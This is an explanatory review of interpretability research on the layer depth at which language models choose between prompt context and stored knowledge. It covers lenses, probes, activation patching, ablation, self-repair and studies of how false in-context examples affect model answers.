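# Where in a language model's layers the choice between context and stored knowledge is made

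## Layers, conflicting sources, and what it means to commit to an answer

A large language model can answer a question from the context, meaning the text in the prompt, or from stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without help from the prompt. Papers often call stored knowledge "parametric knowledge". Usually the two sources agree, or only one is relevant to the question. A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts the answer the model would give from stored knowledge alone.

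Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, use a simple example of conflicting sources. The prompt says "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. The answer "London" follows the context, while "Paris" follows stored knowledge.

Whether a model answers from the context or from stored knowledge depends heavily on the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false one-sentence statement followed by a question about the same fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn, and in that setting the models followed false statements less often for famous facts than for obscure ones. When told to answer from their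 own knowledge, the models followed the context between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Their stored knowledge was the same throughout, so something in the computation must determine which source to use. The question is how far into the computation that happens.

A user's stated opinion is also part of the context, so sycophancy is a special case of context-following. The depth at which the choice between context and stored knowledge is made matters for safety because it would show which layers to monitor and where to intervene. An intervention after the choice has settled may have no effect.

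### How a transformer produces one token

The usual description of the transformer in this research comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, and the model's layers (96 in GPT-3) add to it one after another.

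Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_{0,t}$ for the embedding. Then layer $\ell$ does this:

$$u_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = u_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u_{\ell,t})$$

Models also rescale the vector before each part processes it, which the equations leave out. If $F_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds, the two lines shorten to $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell$. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far.

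The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head at position $t$ assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at $t$. Information about "London" can get from the middle of the prompt to the end only through attention. The MLP transforms each position separately, so it can't fetch anything from other positions, but it is important for recalling stored facts. The actual division of labour is messier than attention supplying "London" and the MLPs supplying "Paris".

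The model predicts the next token using only the final state of the last prompt token, the one position whose attention covers the whole prompt (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026). It normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For the France prompt, the gap between the "London" and "Paris" logits determines their relative probability. If "London" leads by 3, it is about 20 times as probable as "Paris" ($e^3 \approx 20$).

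An answer that leads at one layer can lose its lead later. Layers only add to the residual stream, but a layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of attention heads and MLP neurons that do this.

Some recent models carry several residual streams instead of one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four. Learned maps combine the four streams into one input for each attention or MLP part, spread the output back over them, and mix the streams with one another. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models. A researcher copying the state at layer 20 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash must first decide whether to copy one stream or all four.

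### Relative depth, and a warning about layer numbers

Models differ in their number of layers, so layer numbers are hard to compare directly. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024), for example, compares Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, with Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, corrects for this difference. Layer 16 is at a relative depth of 0.5 in the larger model and 0.57 in the smaller one. Two models may not do the same job at the same relative depth, though there is evidence that their computation goes through broadly similar stages.

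Researchers number layers differently. Zhao and colleagues number the 43 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0 to 42. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) numbers the layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 from 1 to 24. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, number the embedding 0, so their layer 1 is the state after the first layer has run. In a 32-layer model, an off-by-one error changes relative depth by 0.03. That is harmless for a rough comparison, but some effects appear or disappear between one layer and the next, and an intervention at the wrong index would miss them.

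### Four senses of "commit"

"Commit" is a loose word for something that happens to a sum of vectors, and researchers use it (or "decide", or "resolve") for at least four different findings. For a given layer, a model may have committed in the sense that its choice is:

1. readable: a probe can tell from the layer's activations which source the answer will follow;
2. output-ready: the answer is already written in the form that the output step reads;
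3. transferable: transplanting that layer's state into another run carries the choice with it;
4. final: no later layer reverses it.

These can become true at four different layers. Suppose a model with 32 layers, counted from 1, answers "London" to the France prompt. By layer 10, heads have brought to the last position some information that the prompt states an answer and contains no instruction to ignore it. A probe detects this, so the choice is readable. A second run uses the same context and question but adds an instruction to ignore the context, and the model answers "Paris". Copying the last position's layer-10 state from the first run into the second doesn't change the answer, because heads in layers 11 to 16 retrieve the instruction from the second prompt again.

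At layer 17 the copy works and the second run outputs "London", so the choice is now transferable. Decoding layer 17 directly gives neither city, because the state amounts to "use the prompt" and doesn't yet contain the word itself. Attention heads fetch "London" at layer 22, making it output-ready. The MLP in layer 26 then pushes strongly towards "Paris", which leads for two layers until "London" regains the lead at layer 28 and keeps it.

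Depending on how commitment is defined, the model committed at layer 10, 17, 22 or 28 (a relative depth of 0.31, 0.53, 0.69 or 0.88), and four research teams could each correctly report a different one. The four events can also happen in a different order. A head might copy "London" to the last position early on, simply because the word is in the prompt, and make it output-ready well before the model has settled on a source.

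### Five methods and what each one tests

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adapted slightly, the true output is the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add, and the lens sets that remainder to zero:

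$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big]W_U \qquad \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

It tests whether an answer is output-ready.

A probe is a small classifier, often $\sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$, that researchers train on layer $\ell$'s activations $h_\ell$ from many prompts with known labels. Here the label would be whether the model went on to follow the context. High accuracy on new prompts means the choice can be read from those activations, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

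Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is to save the activations from one prompt, run a second prompt that differs in one respect, overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one, and compare the logits, repeating this for every layer of interest. This tests whether copying the activation also transfers the choice between context and stored knowledge. The most informative result is the first layer at which it does, since copying the last position's state after the final layer always reproduces the other run's answer.

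Ablation removes a layer, head or MLP, or overwrites its output with zeros or an average, to see what depends on it. Ablating the layers after a supposed commitment tests whether the choice was final. In the invented model, removing layer 28 would leave "Paris" in front, so the lead that "London" held at layer 22 was not final.

Steering pushes a model's behaviour one way by adding a direction to its activations or by setting the component along that direction to a chosen value. Minder and colleagues set this component after layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where a value of 6 favours "London" and −6 favours "Paris". Steering tests transferability for a single component of the state. If it works, later layers still act on that component.

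### Where the tests disagree in real models

Readability is the easiest of the four to establish and, on its own, the least informative about location. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the 32-layer model Chameleon-7B told two kinds of task apart with accuracy 1.000 at every layer, while an intervention along one particular direction had its largest effect at layer 5, counting from 0. The tasks used different words, so any sufficiently flexible probe could separate them at any depth. Likewise, in the France example, if half the prompts contain "ignore the context", a probe can score perfectly by detecting the word "ignore", long before the model has acted on the instruction.

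A direction that carries the right information may still not affect the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes of Pythia model at eight points in training. Probes were close to perfect from the earliest point on. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push of equal size. Nearly all the others were early in training, and there steering made the answer worse. If this holds generally, probes are much more useful for monitoring models than for intervening on them.

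But a layer can affect the model's output even when steering there has no effect. On a syntax task, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found that steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, while patching the whole state at particular layers changed the model's behaviour. The most likely explanation is that later layers read the information from a different direction than the one the probe found. Patching is therefore stronger evidence about location than probing or steering along the probe's direction.

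Patching can also miss the choice because it may be at a different token from the one patched. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They read its layers with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that first maps a layer's activations forward using the average effect of the layers above it. Across their US questions, the state (here "Texas") became readable at the city's name from about layer 7 and at the last token from about layer 23. They then copied in activations from a run about Oakland. Copying at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying at the last token changed it only from layer 25 on.

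The handover to the last token comes at layer 25, a relative depth of 0.74. "Texas" is still readable there, but the model no longer seems to use it. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the city's name, at layer 21, produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, while the same replacement at the last token never did so in more than 8%. A study of the last position alone would have placed the whole process at layer 25 and missed eighteen layers in which the first half of the answer was already present.

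If the logit lens doesn't find an answer at a layer, that is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't hold it. In the same experiment, the logit lens detected the state at the city's name only at layer 22, fifteen layers after the Jacobian lens did. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often the input token. They developed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before decoding. "Output-ready" therefore describes the form in which a layer holds an answer, and a layer can also hold an answer in other forms.

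Finality is the hardest to measure. The closest standard measure is the saturation layer, which *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) defines as the layer after which the top-ranked token stays the same through to the output. In the 24-layer GPT-2, on ordinary Wikipedia text, 34% of saturation events fell in the last layer and another 15% in the one before it. Late changes in the top-ranked token are evidently common, at least when measured with a lens. Ablation is more direct, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn about backup heads, which compensate when another head stops working. In one case, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If two heads can each produce "London", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and makes both look unimportant.

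The findings above concern the computation of a single token, but a model that writes out its reasoning first can settle on an answer many tokens before stating it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures when this happens by comparing the probabilities of continuing with "yes" and with "no" at each generated token. The commitment point is the first one at which the eventual answer is clearly more probable and after which it stays ahead. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that point came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, and it also came early on some wrong answers.

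## How computation is staged from the first layer to the last

A transformer's early, middle and late layers do different work even on ordinary text, where nothing in the prompt contradicts stored knowledge. Several general studies of these differences suggest at what depth a choice between "London" and "Paris" could plausibly happen. They also show that the usual methods behave differently at different depths. For example, the logit lens shows little in the first half of most networks, whatever the prompt.

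### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much a model depends on each layer. They ran four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with between 12 and 48 layers, on a million tokens of ordinary text. In one experiment they deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer before it to the layer after it. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. They did not retrain the models.

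When one layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers don't depend much on each other's output. Deleting the first layer did far more harm, making the models spread their probability over many tokens instead of favouring a few. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

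These are averages over ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict, so a given middle layer could still be needed for a hard question. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that earlier researchers could remove half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, but a larger loss on maths. Resolving a knowledge conflict could likewise depend on a few particular layers.

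### The four-stage hypothesis

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed that computation goes through four stages:

1. Detokenization. Many words span several tokens, and the first layers join the pieces. Early heads put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than later heads do. In the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. The sign of this stage is that deleting or swapping a layer is catastrophic.
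2. Feature engineering. Up to about the middle of the network, layers build up a description of the text and of the things it mentions. Probes become much more accurate and patching has larger effects, but the logit lens shows almost no progress towards the final prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling. From about the halfway point, layers turn that description into candidate next tokens. "Prediction neurons", which are MLP units that raise the probability of particular tokens, become common and peak at a relative depth of about 0.85. The logit lens starts to close in on the final output.
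4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs make their largest additions to the residual stream.

Ensembling means that many units each contribute a small amount to a prediction. To test this, the researchers trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be the suffix "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than any single-neuron probe, and sometimes better than the model's own top guess. If the model also chooses between "London" and "Paris" by combining many small contributions, there may be no single unit responsible for the choice.

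The stages are useful but approximate. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that a particular kind of token can be processed differently, as in the recall of facts. A revised version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, still presents the stages as a hypothesis. The name of the last stage also doesn't quite fit every model, because in some Pythia models the intermediate prediction becomes less confident in the final layers rather than sharper.

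If the France prompt follows this pattern, a probe should be able to detect which source the model will use some layers before the logit lens shows either city. Finding neither "London" nor "Paris" with the logit lens at a relative depth of 0.4 would then reveal nothing specific to conflicts, because the lens shows no candidate answer that early for almost any prompt.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures of the logit lens to two causes. First, the lens ignores what the later layers add, and because those additions aren't zero on average, it leaves out a constant that the output step relies on. Second, different layers write information in somewhat different directions, a problem the paper calls representation drift, and the output step can read only the last layer's directions.

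The resulting errors are large. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two match. By this measure, the logit lens's average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own average prediction at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

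The tuned lens corrects for both problems by transforming the layer's state before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ supplies the missing constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ maps the directions that layer $\ell$ uses onto those that the output step reads. Each layer has its own pair. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$:

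$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\big\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the right answer, so training doesn't push it to learn facts that the model lacks. It also seems to rely on much the same information as the model. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that mattered most to the lens and erased them from the model's activations. Erasing a direction tended to change the model's output more if that direction mattered more to the lens (a rank correlation of 0.89).

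A tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it can show an answer that later layers have yet to write. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the older logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They wanted to know how close a layer's state was to one from which the answer could be read directly, not what further processing would turn it into. A tuned lens is closer to a probe, so the two lenses can give different layers for the same answer without either being wrong.

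### Common words first, then the options, then the choice

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models fragments of Wikipedia and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. At the first of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, such as "the" and "of". Those ten tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer's guess was outside the thousand most common tokens, later layers changed it almost every time.

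Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. With hardly any context, guessing a common word is the best strategy. The tuned lens might itself produce this preference for common words, since they dominate its training. To check, the researchers retrained it with the weight of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early guess. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens ranked highest in early layers, though probably because it can't decode those layers at all.

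That makes a pure training artefact unlikely, but "guess" may still be too strong. If a state contains almost no information about the next token, even the best lens can only return the base rates, which rank "the" first. The safer conclusion is that the first layer's state is nearly uninformative about the next token. An early "the" in a lens readout is not a commitment in any of the four senses.

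The more relevant experiments, by Gupta and colleagues, used four tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, where the options are A, B, C and D, and a sentiment task, where they are "positive" and "negative". Each prompt began with four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking together in the first half of the network, then competed in the second half. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average all the way to the last layer.

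A patching test supports this division without using a lens. The researchers copied the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. With an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. With a layer past a transition near the middle, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The lens estimate of the transition was at almost the same layer in three of the four models. The estimate was off in Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked among the top sentiment candidates and delayed the point at which the lens method counted the options as complete.

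At that point, a patch can transfer the set of possible answers. The experiment doesn't show when a patch can transfer the choice between A and B, which would require patching between two MMLU questions with different answers. In a knowledge conflict, a patch that turns "Paris" into "London" might likewise transfer either the choice of source or the city itself, and the layer at which it starts to work could depend on which one it transfers. The France prompt also doesn't list its options, so the model has to find both candidates before it can choose between them.

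The first token of a longer answer takes more layers to predict than a one-token answer. When Pythia-6.9B was given factual questions from MQuAKE, a correct one-token answer first reached the top rank at about layer 15, and the first token of a longer answer at about layer 25. Later tokens take fewer layers because the earlier ones make them easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". For three-token answers, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

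Those figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the later tokens still appeared at earlier layers than the first token, but longer answers no longer needed more depth than one-token answers. The gap between layers 15 and 25 is still 0.31 of a single model's depth. Two studies of knowledge conflict could disagree by that much just because one used one-token answers and the other used long names.

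### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Layers in the first and second halves of the network also contribute differently. Csordás and colleagues compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what is already there, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on a handful of grade-school maths problems. In the first half, the additions are large and mostly point against the existing contents, in effect erasing some of them. Around the middle, the additions shrink sharply, especially those from attention, and start to reinforce the existing contents.

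They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these contributions a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them very little, but it altered the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. In a variant, they skipped a layer only at earlier token positions and looked at the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

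They interpret the later layers as refining the output without building on one another's results. Each layer separately adjusts the prediction for the current token, using information gathered in the first half. If so, the second half is poorly suited to a choice that takes several dependent steps, such as detecting that two sources disagree, selecting one and then retrieving its answer. The earlier steps would have to happen by about the middle layers.

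The halfway point is only a tendency in some models, though, and shouldn't be assumed for others. Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, starts combining information across token positions only at around layer 40, and a single layer does most of the combining. In the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues with Gemma-3-4B-it, replacing the state at the city's name still changed the answer up to layer 24 of 34, a relative depth of 0.71.

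Csordás and colleagues also provide some of the best support for comparing models by relative depth. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. But they tested only one pair of models from one family, so the result is weak evidence about whether a Llama layer matches a Gemma layer at the same relative depth.

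### Do harder problems use more depth?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that harder predictions use more layers. They also found that determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found something similar in Pythia-12B. The tuned lens's top prediction tended to stop changing at a deeper layer for examples that the model had taken longer to learn in training, on all eleven multiple-choice tasks in their results (rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66).

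Csordás and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They summarised each prompt with a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is how much skipping layer $\ell$ changes the computation at later token positions. If only layers 10 and 20 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 15. The score stayed flat as maths problems got harder and as MQuAKE questions required more steps (such as finding a person's country and then that country's capital).

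In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended this to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They compared everyday common-sense questions, grade-school maths and competition maths, and found that the models did not consistently use more of their depth on harder questions. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth per token than ordinary ones.

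These studies mostly measure different things. Gupta and colleagues record the layer at which a particular token becomes visible to a lens, and they count a token as hard if it is difficult to predict from the text before it. The depth score records which layers affect later positions. By design it excludes effects on the current token, which is what the second half of the network mainly affects. A problem that Csordás and colleagues count as hard can also consist of many easy tokens. So an answer could become visible ten layers later without changing the depth score, and both findings could be right.

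The evidence on each side also has problems. Part of the effect for common words comes from the measurement itself. If "the" is the top prediction at layer 1 by default, the lens records an early arrival whenever the model ends up predicting "the", even if no layer has worked anything out. Nouns don't have this advantage. Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which would hide a delay in the few hard ones. Their depth estimates also vary more between their three definitions of depth than between tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B on common-sense questions, the three definitions gave 0.69, 0.95 and 0.97 of the network, while the largest difference between tasks under any one definition was 0.04. One small model had an effective depth of layer 20, 1 or 24 depending on the task, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

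Curth and colleagues ran the fairest test so far. They wrote short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships. In one of the shortest, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to supply the word for what Elizabeth is to Michael ("daughter"). The researchers control the difficulty by choosing the number of relationships, and because every answer is a single token, they don't have to average over tokens.

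In most of the smaller models, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In the largest ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 40-layer Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for the easy ones. Patching showed that as the stories got longer, information about each relationship generally left its own word at an earlier layer, so more layers took part in combining the relationships. Retraining all of a model's weights on the task made the link between difficulty and depth much clearer, but the retrained models lost their general language ability. The evidence therefore favours the modest claim that, in larger models, single hard predictions appear a few layers later than easy ones, rather than half the network later.

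The same experiments show that the answer read from an intermediate layer may differ from the model's final answer. In almost all the models, the total probability of family words fell again in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on up to 50% of the 10-step stories at intermediate layers, but on only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers attributed this partly to the prompt, which lacked the model's usual chat format. Other work has found that models also lose correct answers in late layers when the prompt contains false examples.

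### Self-repair, and why ablation understates a layer's role

Backup heads are one case of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, by replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on unrelated prompts.

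For each layer, the study compared two quantities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and the rest of the network can respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

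Part of this compensation comes from other attention layers taking over, and part from MLPs that stop counteracting the deleted component. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "London" and a later MLP responds by removing 2.1. If a researcher deletes the head, the MLP no longer removes anything, so the logit falls by only 0.9 and the head looks minor even though it contributed 3. At layer 23 of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs in this way.

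Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that self-repair also happens on ordinary text and when only one head is removed. They define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found it in many later layers of several model families, but it was noisy. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's own contribution on another, and then removing the head improved the prediction.

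Some of this repair happens even in the very last layer, where nothing comes afterwards to take over. The cause is the rescaling before the output step, which divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

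If a token has a logit of 15 and a head directly contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head when $S/S'$ is just 1.02 lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. On average, rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication. Replacing a head's output with zeros distorts the length most, and in Pythia-160M it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

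So some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and doesn't reflect any backup inside the model. The rest may arise because many heads can do the same job. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the first head to detect an unfinished task performs it and signals that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head performs the task instead. They saw this with heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence. When they gave the later "backup" heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backups started copying names too. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, don't seem to have such backups.

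Self-repair probably explains part of the robustness that Lad and colleagues found, and it makes a null result from ablation hard to interpret. A large effect is easier to trust, because repair is usually incomplete and the most important parts still tend to stand out. Rushing and Nanda recommend replacing a part's output with its output on other text instead of with zeros, or holding the rescaling fixed. It also helps to measure both the direct and total effects, since self-repair is likely when a part's direct effect is large but its total effect is small.

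## Reading the choice from intermediate layers

Reading a layer's state with a lens or a probe avoids self-repair because it doesn't change the model's computation. Researchers have used both methods to look for the depth at which a model settles on one of two conflicting answers. Many results fall near the middle of the network, though they often concern different events.

### False examples and the critical layer

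Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, created a conflict with worked examples instead of a false statement. Each prompt contained up to 40 labeled texts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new text to label. The labels were all correct in one version, while in the other the researchers permuted them, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and vice versa. The model could continue the false pattern or classify the new text correctly, as it could often do without any examples.

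The study covered 14 datasets and 11 models. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after 40 false examples than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the share of answers that matched the false pattern roughly doubled as the number of examples grew, so the model was copying the pattern and not just making more random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of prompt. After a certain depth, it kept rising with correct examples but dropped with false ones. They call this depth the critical layer and locate it at the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size.

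The critical layer differed between models but was nearly the same across datasets, from hate speech to news topics. On all but two datasets, GPT-J's accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 (a relative depth of about 0.5). Pythia-6.9B's diverged at layer 9 of 32 (0.28), and Llama-2-7B's diverged between layers 13 and 17 of 32 (0.41 to 0.53).

With false examples, decoding from the middle layers gave better answers than running the whole model, an effect the researchers call overthinking. In Llama-2-7B, decoding after layer 19 beat the final output on all 14 datasets. Decoding early is equivalent to zeroing every later layer. To find out which part of those layers lowers accuracy, the researchers also zeroed only the attention or only the MLPs in the late layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

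| Model (layers) | Zeroed after layer | False labels: full model | Late layers zeroed | Only late attention zeroed | Only late MLPs zeroed | Correct labels: full model → late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (48) | 30 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 → 53.7 |
| GPT-J (28) | 16 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 → 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (44) | 32 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 → 62.2 |

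In GPT-J, stopping early recovered about ten points of accuracy when the labels were false and lost 1.5 when they were correct. Zeroing only the attention in late layers had almost the same effect. GPT-NeoX gained less than the standard error of about 1.5 points, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

Halawi and colleagues suggest that a model computes whether each example's label is correct only around the critical layer, so only later heads can use that information. They used a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals to find heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new item. Removing the five highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads narrowed the gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely narrowed it. When only half the example labels were false,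 the reduction was about 15%.

The critical layer is weaker evidence about when the two prompts start to have different effects, because similar accuracies at layer 5 may only mean that the lens can't decode that layer. The results do show that the lens could often decode the correct answer by layer 16 of GPT-J, even though the model didn't give it as its final answer. That answer also seems to come from stored knowledge. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a film-review dataset, decoding from earlier layers no longer beat chance when the examples were false. The middle layers evidently relied on what the original label words mean.

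On factual questions, the correct answer can also lose first place very late in the model. *CoRect* (2026) applied the logit lens to 500 knowledge conflicts built from the Natural Questions dataset. In 128 of them, the correct answer ranked first until the last layer, where a different token replaced it. Conflict may not be the cause, because GPT-2's top-ranked token also often changes in the last layer on ordinary text. Showing that conflict caused the 128 cases would require the same count for questions without conflict.

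### Does detecting a conflict come before choosing a source?

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, tried to separate a model's detection of a conflict between a passage and its stored knowledge from its choice of which to use. They trained probes on the state at the last prompt token of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

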